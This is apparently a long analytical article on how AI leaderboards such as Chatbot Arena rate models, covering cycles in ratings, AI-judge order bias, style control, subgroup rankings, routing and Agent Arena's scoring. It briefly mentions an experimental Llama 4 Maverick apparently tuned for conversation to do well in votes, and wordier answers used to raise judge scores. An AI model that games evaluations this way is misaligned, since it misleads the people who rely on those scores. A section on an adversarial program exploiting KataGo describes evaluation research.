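The cyclic part gives A an extra 74.7 points against B, B the same against C, and C the same against A. Each model gains as much against one rival as it loses against the other, so the cyclic part cancels out in the averages. Ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly only if the implied gaps add to zero around every loop of three models.

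Results can be cyclic in many more ways when a list is long. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part of the results for m competitors can vary in (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent ways. For the 427 models on Arena's November list, that is 90,525, compared with only 426 independent gaps between ratings. How much of this cyclic variation occurs in real votes has to be measured.

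To represent part of it, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo rating. In its simplest version, each competitor has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

log-odds(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + x(A)·y(B) − y(A)·x(B)

The extra term changes sign when A and B swap places, as it must. If x and y are treated as coordinates, and rock, scissors and paper are spaced evenly around a circle, each has the same advantage over the next.

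The team tried this on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. Two of the three were versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, one relying on a value network, which judges positions, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an older program called Zen.

| Contest | Observed win rate | Predicted by Elo | Predicted with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
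| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three contests. The rating with more numbers per model predicted all three correctly, but the researchers had fitted it to those same results, and adding numbers always improves that kind of fit.

### The wrong order without any cycle

Ratings can also go wrong when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each rival and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. The players have a clear order, and weak transitivity holds. But player 2 wins more games overall, so its fitted rating is 77 points higher than player 1's. That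 gap implies that player 1 has a 39% chance of beating player 2, when it actually wins 55% of their games.

On a leaderboard, this would penalise a model that people slightly prefer to every other model, if a rival beat weak models by much larger margins. Such a case violates strong transitivity, which requires the preferred model to beat weak models at least as often as its rival does.

The researchers' solution gives each player a strength u and a consistency v:

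log-odds(A over B) = v(A) × v(B) × (u(A) − u(B))

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, whereas an inconsistent player's results are all closer to 50%. The formula can put the three players in the right order. The underlying method can also represent cycles. The team tested it by hiding 20% of the win rates in a range of games played by computer programs, and it predicted the hidden rates better than Elo on average. The gains were largest in games known for cycles, such as a simplified form of poker.

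### What chess and other games show

Bertrand and colleagues also analysed 4.7 million games between strong chess players on Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy game. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. The StarCraft results looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, grouped players from more than a billion online games into narrow rating bands and counted cycles, in which band A outscored band B, B outscored C, and C outscored A. They found many cycles among weaker players. Cycles were most common between about 1,300 and 1,700 points, where most players are, and rarer at both ends of the rating scale. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in Chinese chess.

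However, the method cannot show that individual players form cycles. A band counted as beating another if its average score was even slightly above zero, so bands of nearly equal strength could form a cycle by chance. Where two bands had played no games against each other, the team used the score that the ratings predicted, and predicted scores alone cannot form a cycle. These gaps were probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, and may explain part of the peak in the middle.

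A cycle can't improve forecasts if there are too few games to reveal it. In tests by Tang and colleagues, ratings that allow for matchups beat plain Elo for Hearthstone decks but not for tennis players, who had far fewer results each. In their simulated games, simple ratings did better than richer ones when data was scarce, even if the simple formula was wrong, but worse when data was plentiful.

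### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that cycles can persist at the highest level of play, where researchers had expected them to fade. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The training took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo.

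The resulting attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

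One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. This eventually stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, using a slight variation of the trick.

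KataGo's rating can still predict its results against ordinary players, but it fails for opponents outside the pool that produced it, especially those built to find a weakness. On Arena, models answer without seeing each other's answers, so they can't exploit each other's weaknesses. Hostile users can, and votes on ordinary requests give little indication of how a model would respond to them.

### Cycles among AI judges

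Many evaluations replace human voters with an AI judge, which makes it easier to compare every pair of answers to the same request and look for cycles directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this with AlpacaEval, which uses a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They used two OpenAI models as judges, showed them each pair of answers in both orders, and averaged the resulting preferences.

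The table gives the share of requests on which the judge's preferences between three models were inconsistent. Any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie in the higher figures but not in the figures in brackets.

| Strength of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% (0.25%) | 21.37% (1.12%) |
| One well ahead of two similar models | 5.96% (1.24%) | 22.48% (0.25%) |
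| Two similar models well ahead of one | 3.98% (0.99%) | 22.86% (1.86%) |
| All similar | 8.45% (2.86%) | 20.87% (1.99%) |

The higher figures overstate the problem. If a judge prefers A to B 52% of the time and B to C 52% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will prefer A to C 54% of the time. The method records these preferences as two ties and a win, which it counts as a violation even though they fit the formula perfectly. Full cycles affected less than 3% of requests in every case.

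A low rate of cycles does not prove good judgement, either. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences depended heavily on the order of the answers, but it produced few full cycles once the researchers averaged over both orders. They suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers, then decided the outcome consistently.

The order of the answers also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency. When it compared three similar models, with near-ties counted, its preferences were inconsistent on 68 requests. On 67 of those, swapping the order changed its choice for at least one pair. Among the 217 requests on which its choices never depended on order, only one was inconsistent. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding made its choices less dependent on order, but raised the number of inconsistent requests from 68 to 153.

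Zarei, Chang and colleagues found much the same with newer judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, the summaries were edited to similar lengths, and four AI judges compared them. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts. Among sets of three summaries for which the judge made the same choice in both orders for every pair, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. In some settings, though, fewer than 165 of the 800 sets met this condition, because order had decided so many of the verdicts.

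Other studies report much higher rates, partly because they count differently. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 67.96% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to any inconsistent group, and a single contradiction can put many answers in such a group. They counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties. When they removed contradictory verdicts from the data used to train a small judge, its share fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, while its agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

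Inconsistencies on single requests mostly cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged across all requests. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 20 models produced no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. The judge rated one version of GPT-4 level with GPT-4o, but that version beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

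Small discrepancies like this matter when an evaluation compares every model with a single baseline. The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, producing 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same place in all of them, and an average of 61% kept their place between any two rankings. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings made the ranking less arbitrary and raised its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.950 to 0.964, after adjusting for answer length. Arena's ratings avoid the baseline problem because voters compare each model with many others.

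### Telling a real cycle from noise in human votes

There is less evidence on human voters. Matchup ratings did not improve on Elo for Chatbot Arena votes, so large and widespread matchup effects are unlikely. However, Tang and colleagues did not count cycles, and ratings that are accurate on average could still be badly wrong for a few pairs of models. Arena's voters are also more varied than a single AI judge, which makes the cycles Condorcet described more plausible.

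Counting cycles in the recorded votes would greatly overstate how many real cycles there are. If three models are equally good, each pair's result is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations of results form a cycle, so chance alone would produce one a quarter of the time. With 427 models there are nearly 13 million sets of three, many of them made up of models with almost equal ratings.

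One check is to add up the implied rating gaps around the loop, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the true total is zero. With n votes in each pair and closely matched models,

standard error of the total ≈ 602 / √n

Suppose A's true win rate against B is 52%, and B has the same rate against C, and C against A. Each gap is 14 rating points, so the gaps around the cycle add up to about 42. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error of that total is 60 points, too large to detect the cycle. At about 800 votes per pair, the expected total reaches significance at the 95% level, which would show that no three ratings can fit all three win rates. Confirming the cycle itself takes about 2,400 votes per pair, because each model must be clearly ahead of the next. The average pair on Arena has far fewer.

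Analysts can also check for cycles without a formula by splitting the votes at random and counting how many of the cycles in one half reappear in the other. If three models are equal, the same cycle will reappear only one time in eight, whereas a real cycle will usually reappear if there are enough votes. Finding no cycles in a small sample is also weak evidence that there are none. One of Zarei and colleagues' judges produced none in 117 sets of three, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

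Some methods for cleaning up AI judges' verdicts treat cycles as errors and remove them. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) does this, but acknowledges that preferences can be genuinely cyclic when one answer is more accurate and another more creative. Removing such votes from a public leaderboard would make the ratings look more consistent by discarding real differences in what people want. A buyer with two candidates could avoid the problem by running a few hundred direct comparisons on their own requests, because a choice between two models does not depend on transitivity.

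## Dependence on prompts, voters and writing style

The chance that one model beats another can change with the prompt, the voter or the presentation of the answers. Because of this context dependence, direct comparisons between two models help a buyer only if they use the buyer's own requests. Context dependence differs from matchup dependence, which comes from the particular pair of models being compared. For example, one set of ratings could perfectly predict every pairing on coding prompts, and another set could do the same on writing prompts. There would then be no matchup dependence within either kind of work, but ratings fitted to all the votes together could be wrong about both.

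### The same two models in a different mix

Suppose model A beats model B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If c is the share of prompts that are about coding, then

A's share of all votes = c × 70% + (1 − c) × 40%

| Coding prompts | A's share of votes | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 28% | 48% | −11 |
| 10% | 43% | −49 |

Model A leads model B when the prompts are evenly mixed, but trails by 49 points when only a tenth of them are about coding. Each result is correct for its own mix. Arena's mix also changes over time. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published in November 2025, reported that software and IT made up about 28% of Arena's prompts. A year later, they made up about a third of the votes on its text leaderboard. A shift of that size would be enough to bring A level with B, even if neither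 model changed.

More votes from the old mix would make a wrong prediction for the new mix look more certain without correcting it. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in simulations where some AI judges were better than others at telling models apart. When a standard Bradley-Terry fit treated all the judges as equal, its intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew.

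### Clay, grass and hard courts

Some tennis players are much better on one surface than on others. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) analysed 144 matches between Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. Of these, 84 were on hard courts, 48 on clay and 12 on grass, so an Elo rating that combines all the matches favours whoever is strongest on hard courts.

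The alternative is to rate players separately on each surface. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) estimated these ratings for the end of 2018. Nadal had 2,061 points on clay, 145 more than Djokovic, but only 1,932 on indoor hard courts, one point behind Federer. Each separate rating is based on fewer matches, which makes it less certain. The standard deviations were 58 to 70 points on hard courts and 72 to 83 on grass, where there were far fewer matches. A 95% interval for a grass rating therefore extends about 150 points either way, which is about as large as Nadal's lead on clay.

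Tennis ratings based on one surface alone do not predict matches very well, according to the statistics site Tennis Abstract. The site gets better forecasts by averaging a player's rating on that surface with their overall rating. Dominic Thiem, for example, was rated 2,066 overall but 1,602 on grass, so his blended grass rating was 1,834.

An invented example shows why blending overall and surface ratings helps. Suppose a player's true clay rating is 50 points above their true overall rating. If the estimated overall rating has a standard error of 20 points, it will typically differ from the true clay rating by about 54 points. A clay-only rating with a standard error of 70 points will typically be off by 70. If the two errors are independent, the average of the two ratings will typically be off by only about 44. Equal weights are not always best, and the surface rating should get more weight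 as its sample grows.

Even a good adjustment for court surface leaves most of the uncertainty about who will win a tennis match. In Tennis Abstract's *Unpredictable Bounces, Predictable Results*, the official rankings have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.208 for men's matches in 2016, and betting odds, which can reflect the surface and much else, have 0.189. *How well do Elo-based ratings predict professional tennis matches?* compared forecasts for five Grand Slam tournaments. Betting odds, standard Elo and surface-adjusted Elo all did relatively well, with standard Elo doing especially well for women's matches and surface-adjusted Elo for men's. The benefit of separate ratings for each surface seems to depend on the competition. Leaderboards with small categories could blend category and overall ratings in the same way.

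### Taking style out of the score

Presentation also affects votes. LMSYS (2024) introduced style control in August of that year to estimate how much of a model's rating came from the length and formatting of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length alone, the formula becomes

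log-odds(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + w × (L(A) − L(B)) / (L(A) + L(B))

Here r is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, L is the length of its answer, and w is the effect of length on the vote. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

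The calculation estimates w and the strengths together, and can separate them because the lengths of a model's answers vary from prompt to prompt. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, w will be positive. The adjusted ratings then predict how people would vote if the two answers were equally long. Arena's version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings from a later version of the regression. If these are natural log-odds for a difference of one standard deviation, as is usual, they correspond to about 41 and 5 rating points.

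That version also added terms for emojis and tone, with an AI model classifying each answer's tone. Both adjustments moved well-known models:

| Style terms added | Models that fell | Models that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Emojis and tone as well | Grok-3, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick | Claude 3.7 |

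On hard prompts, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place. The experimental Maverick's fall is consistent with Meta having tuned it for conversation. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

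### Whether style should count

Li and colleagues treat length as a confounder, a factor that distorts the comparison between models. But a model determines how long its own answers are. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which adjusts AI judges' verdicts for length, instead calls length an unwanted mediator, a route by which the model influences the verdict. Removing the effect of length gives an estimate of which model people would prefer if both wrote equally long answers.

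Whether a rating should control for style depends on how someone will use the model. A company that feeds the answers into other software, or tells the model exactly how to format them, has little use for a rating that rewards attractive headings. People who read the answers directly may find headings and fuller explanations helpful, and for them style control removes part of what makes one model better than another. Scale's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, although many users would choose the faster of two equally good models.

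The regression also cannot separate voters' preference for length itself from their preference for the content that comes with it. For example, Li and colleagues note that an answer may be both longer and better because it explains its reasoning. Style control could then credit length with some of the benefit of good reasoning and underrate thorough models. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials to settle this. A trial of formatting could use the same text with and without headings. Length is harder to test because lengthening an answer usually changes its content.

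The case for adjusting AI judges' scores is stronger. Length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking and made it harder for developers to raise a model's score with wordier answers. Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured long answers more than human voters did.

On leaderboards based on human votes, a reader can compare a model's rating with and without style control. A large difference means that the model's appeal depends heavily on presentation.

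### Questions that sound like an expert's

Arena Expert is a separate leaderboard for the 5.5% of Arena's prompts that seem to come from specialists. A language model labels the prompts from their wording alone, so the people voting may not be experts. For example, a student's vote could be included if they pasted in a difficult exam question.

Expert prompts separate the leading models more clearly than prompts in general. Among the top 30 models, ratings on expert prompts spanned 84 points. Small samples spread ratings out by chance, so LMArena compared this with random samples of the same size. The average span in those samples was 56 points for prompts of all kinds and 66 for prompts in Arena's broader "hard" category.

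The order changes too. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert ratings for 139 models:

| Model | General rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |

By these ratings, Opus should win 49 of 100 votes against Grok on general prompts and 65 on expert ones. A buyer who looked only at the general ratings would think the two models were about equally good. Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others had a median loss of 9. Opus, however, gained more without extended reasoning than with it.

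Opus's 85-point gain was the largest of any model, so luck probably contributed to it. Anthropic had also released Opus only a week earlier, so its score may have been imprecise. On the expert list a month before, two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had margins of error of 26 and 36 points, but errors of that size could hardly explain the whole 105-point gap between Opus and Grok.

### A ranking for each language

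In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, covering 116 languages. They fitted 388 separate rankings to votes grouped mainly by language, language family and type of task. The top five models' positions in the language-family rankings differed from their overall positions by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

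Moondra and colleagues' main result is that five rankings could cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a certain chance of winning, apparently 65% here. They conclude that the overall ranking hides a few groups of voters, each with consistent preferences that conflict with those of the other groups.

This result is much weaker than it looks, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings favours the winner. Five unrelated random rankings would each have an even chance of doing so, and at least one would succeed in

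1 − (1/2)⁵ = 97% of votes

To reach that figure at the 65% threshold, the random rankings would also need large gaps between models, which rankings based on few votes tend to have. The team accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, although ranking 52 models means estimating 51 gaps. It also scored the rankings on the same votes used to fit them. One set of five rankings that covered at least 95% of votes at that threshold came from Thai prompts, creative prompts in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. These prompts are unlikely to represent the main groups of Arena's voters.

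The paper also understates the differences between leading models. It converts a 50-point lead into a 53% chance of winning, but on Arena's scale the chance is 57%.

Language probably affects how models rank. Models' places varied even across the 15 most common languages, whose rankings rest on more votes. Ratings also spread out more when votes were grouped by language than when they were grouped at random, although this comparison is fair only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. A better test would fit a ranking to half of the German votes, for example, and check whether it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

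### Who is voting

On HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records voters' backgrounds, model rankings differed most between age groups. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older voters. People aged 55 and over declared a tie in 12.5% of comparisons, while those under 35 did so in 9.7%.

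Some of these shifts must be due to chance. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used HUMAINE votes on 15 models. The smallest ethnic group in that data cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models. If members of that group preferred one model in a pair 55% of the time, the other would still win a majority of 13 votes more than a third of the time.

Profession also affects preferences, though apparently only slightly. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tested this with 108,176 prompts from Scale's leaderboard, where voters' jobs are known from their CVs. They fitted the votes with and without terms for profession. Their measure of the improvement in fit would average 209 if profession made no difference, but it was 393, or 305 after they controlled for the topic of the prompt. Improvements this large are very unlikely to arise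 by chance if the votes are independent.

The effect is small, though. The excess over 209 is about what a forecaster would gain by correcting a 2-percentage-point error in every win probability, or a 1.5-point error after controlling for topic. The effect can be larger for particular models. On coding tasks, for example, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models clearly higher than other voters did.

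Rankings based on a single user's votes are very noisy. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed a personal ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings. They conclude that the overall leaderboard is misleading for most users.

But these users had submitted only about 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models, so each model received roughly six votes per user if each prompt led to one vote. A rating based on six votes has a standard error of about 140 points, even against opponents whose strength is known exactly. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, a user who agreed completely with the crowd would show a correlation of about 0.6 at best, so the Elo result is compatible with fairly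 modest differences in taste. The Bradley-Terry result probably arose because that method is unstable with so few votes, since the same votes produced a clear correlation under Elo.

### Predicting a ranking from the prompt

Separate leaderboards need many votes for each category. SQL database queries make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would require up to about a million votes overall. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a language model to predict the ranking for any prompt.

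"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" starts with an existing language model and replaces the part that produces words with one that produces a rating for each of 130 models. It then trains this modified model on up to 1.5 million past prompts so that the ratings predict the votes as well as possible. The Bradley-Terry formula still turns the ratings into the chance that one model beats another, but the ratings now depend on the prompt.

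The method can predict how models will compare on a new prompt without seeing their answers, because it learns from votes on similar prompts. For example, it predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would do much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic but worse on a suspenseful horror story.

On 41,507 votes that Frick and colleagues held back from training, the method predicted voters' choices better than the overall leaderboard did, by a margin several times the leaderboard's own advantage over random guessing. Part of the gain may come from predicting which prompts lead to ties, if the test counted ties. Still, matchup ratings did not improve on Elo for Chatbot Arena votes, and this contrast suggests that the prompt matters much more than how two particular models match up.

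The team also tested the method live on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, using the predicted rankings to route each prompt to the model expected to do best on it. All the routers scored above the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, which had 1,364 points. The best router had 1,389, enough to win about 54 of 100 votes against Gemini. The routers shared 8,616 votes, so the best router's exact lead is uncertain, and picking the best of several tends to overstate it slightly. In February 2026, Arena released its own router, Max, based on more than 5 million votes.

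The gain was much smaller on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with verifiable answers. The largest router scored 59.3%, while always using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 59.2%. The smaller routers scored between 54.9% and 58.4%. Preferences learned from votes were still useful for choosing among models of very unequal ability, but routing with them did not clearly beat always using the best single model.

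### When old votes can predict a new mix

A buyer whose prompts differ from Arena's can reweight existing votes. Each vote's weight is its category's share of the buyer's prompts divided by that category's share of Arena's. Suppose the votes comparing models A and B are split evenly between coding and writing, and A wins 70% of the coding votes and 40% of the writing votes. If a tenth of the buyer's prompts concern coding and the rest concern writing, coding votes get a weight of 0.2 and writing votes 1.8. A's predicted share of the votes then falls from 55% to 43%.

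The calculation must average win rates, not ratings. Suppose A beats B on 99% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts, and coding makes up 15% of the mix. A would win just under 49% of all votes. Averaging the rating differences with the same weights would put A 60 points ahead, because the extreme coding result has too much influence. Frick and colleagues avoid this by predicting win rates for each prompt and then fitting a single set of ratings to their average. With predictions for 100 to 250 prompts, they could closely reproduce Arena's rankings for Chinese and for mathematics.

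Reweighting works only if the old votes include enough examples of everything in the new mix. The effective number of votes is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 1% of 10,000 votes concern legal work but half of a buyer's prompts do, reweighting the votes to match the buyer's prompts gives each legal vote a weight of 50. The 10,000 votes then give only about as much precision as 400 equally weighted votes, and the standard error of the gap between two closely matched models rises from 3.5 rating points to 17. When LMArena weighted occupations equally to find the best all-round model, it used only the eight largest of its 23 categories because the smaller ones would have made the ratings too uncertain.

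The win rates within each category must also be the same in both settings, which is doubtful when categories are broad. In Scale's data, legal professionals wrote 3.7% of the prompts on legal and policy topics. Their share was 16.6% for prompts about court pleadings and motions, but 1.5% for those about visas and immigration. A law firm that gave "legal" votes more weight would mostly be emphasizing questions from the public.

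Reweighting cannot help with a situation that never appeared in the votes, because the formula would divide by a share of zero. Prompt-to-Leaderboard will still produce a ranking for an unfamiliar prompt, but there are no votes to check it against. Votes are also missing from people who never visit Arena and for tasks its voters do not set, such as hours of unsupervised work by an agent. Predictions for these cases need evidence from the new setting.

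## Does rank carry over to other kinds of work?

A company choosing an AI model to repair software may have only Arena's chat ratings to go by. The ratings transfer well if the models that do better in chat also repair software better. Testing this requires scoring the same models in both settings and comparing the results.

The usual summary is a rank correlation. Spearman's version uses the difference d between a model's places on the two lists, with places counted only among the n models that appear on both:

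ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A high correlation among existing models does not mean that raising a model's score on one benchmark will raise its score on the other. For example, training on Arena data doubled one model's win rate on ArenaHard but left its MMLU score flat.

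### Why the leaders are harder to sort

A leaderboard can separate weak models from strong ones and still be a poor guide to how the top ten compare, because their scores span a narrow range. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose that across all models, chat ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with success at some other job. The ratings then account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in success, and things the ratings miss account for the other 19%. Now keep only a group of leaders whose ratings have a tenth of the full list's standard deviation. The part that the ratings explain shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.81% of the original variance, but the 19% stays as it was. Among the leaders, the ratings explain 0.81 / 19.81, or about 4%, and the square root of that is a correlation of 0.2. In general,

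r(leaders) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation across all models and u is the leaders' spread divided by the full spread. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level. It applies to correlations between scores, but rank correlations shrink in much the same way.

| Correlation across all models | Half the spread | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
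| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If models' scores on two kinds of work both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.9 between them means that the higher-rated of two random models on the first kind is also better at the second 86% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, it is better only 56% of the time, which doesn't help a buyer much.

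Ratings can predict performance on other work much less well among the top models, because those models' ratings are close together. On one Arena text list, the top ten ratings have a standard deviation of about 12 points, against about 93 for the first 315 models. With that difference in spread, a correlation of 0.9 across the 315 models would fall to 0.26 among the top ten. More votes would hardly help, because the published margins of error imply that chance accounts for only about a tenth of the variance among the top ten ratings.

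Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the spread in ratings among the top four models shrank from roughly 97 points to 22 in about a year. The ratings have therefore probably become a worse guide to choosing among those four, even if they sort the whole list as well as before.

### Fast chess and shuffled pieces

Chess players earn ratings in one format and then play in others, so chess can test whether rank carries over, with far more data behind each rating. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns studied blitz tournaments, where each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. Players' blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in their ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

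Chess ratings from slow games predict performance in fast games well when players differ widely in strength. Among a few grandmasters with a tenth of that spread, the same relationship would give a correlation of only 0.2.

Chess960 changes the game more than a faster clock does. It shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memorised openings nearly useless. In the final of the 2019 world championship in this format, Wesley So beat Magnus Carlsen with four wins and two draws, although Carlsen's classical rating was more than 100 points higher. By the rating formula, So should have scored at most about 36%. Six games are too few to measure how well classical ratings predict Chess960 results. Both players were also near the top of the world list, so this result could happen even if classical and Chess960 strength were highly correlated overall.

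### Inside the programmer's editor

Copilot Arena, which the Chatbot Arena team announced in November 2024, is a code editor extension that collects votes while programmers work. It suggests the next piece of code from two unnamed models, and the programmer accepts one suggestion with a keystroke. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 11,000 of these choices between ten models. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes and 0.48 with its general votes. The correlation was 0.1 or lower with most fixed benchmarks, which have set questions and answers.

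Ten models are too few to conclude that votes transfer to real programming and fixed tests do not. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and the interval for 0.48 runs from about −0.2 to 0.85, so it isn't clear that coding votes predicted programmers' choices better than general votes did. The ten were also mostly strong models of their time, and this narrow range of ability would have lowered all of these correlations.

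Chat and code-editor rankings could plausibly differ because an editor often needs a model to fill a gap in the middle of a file quickly, which chat votes don't test. Willison reported an early ranking for this task in which Codestral 25.01, a specialist coding model from Mistral, tied for first with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of DeepSeek V2.5.

### Scoring work instead of votes

Agents do more of the job than code-completion tools. They plan a task, run commands, search the web and write files, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Comparing two side by side would mean following two long pieces of work at once, so Arena dropped the pairwise vote for its Agent Arena leaderboard, which launched on June 4, 2026.

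In Arena (2026), each session gets one randomly chosen model as its orchestrator, the model that decides which tools to call. Arena does not reveal the model's name, even after the user gives feedback. Arena reports that in one week, users brought 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, averaging about 16.5 tool calls per session. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research at 10.8%.

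Random assignment matters because people who choose their own model may save the expensive ones for the hardest tasks, which makes strong models look worse than they are. If chance decides, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks, and a difference in average outcomes is a fair estimate of the difference the model makes. Arena calls its measure net improvement:

net improvement = average outcome in the model's sessions − average outcome across all models

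Suppose three models finish 80%, 70% and 60% of their tasks, and the best one handles half of all sessions while the others handle a quarter each. The plain average over sessions is 72.5%. Arena corrects for the unequal session counts by weighting each session in inverse proportion to its model's chance of being chosen. Each model then counts equally, so the average becomes 70% and the net improvements are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

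It makes this calculation separately for several outcomes, which it calls signals, and then averages the results. The signals have changed a good deal since June:

| Signal at launch | What it measured | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final approval or disapproval of a task | Same measure, renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints during a task | Unchanged |
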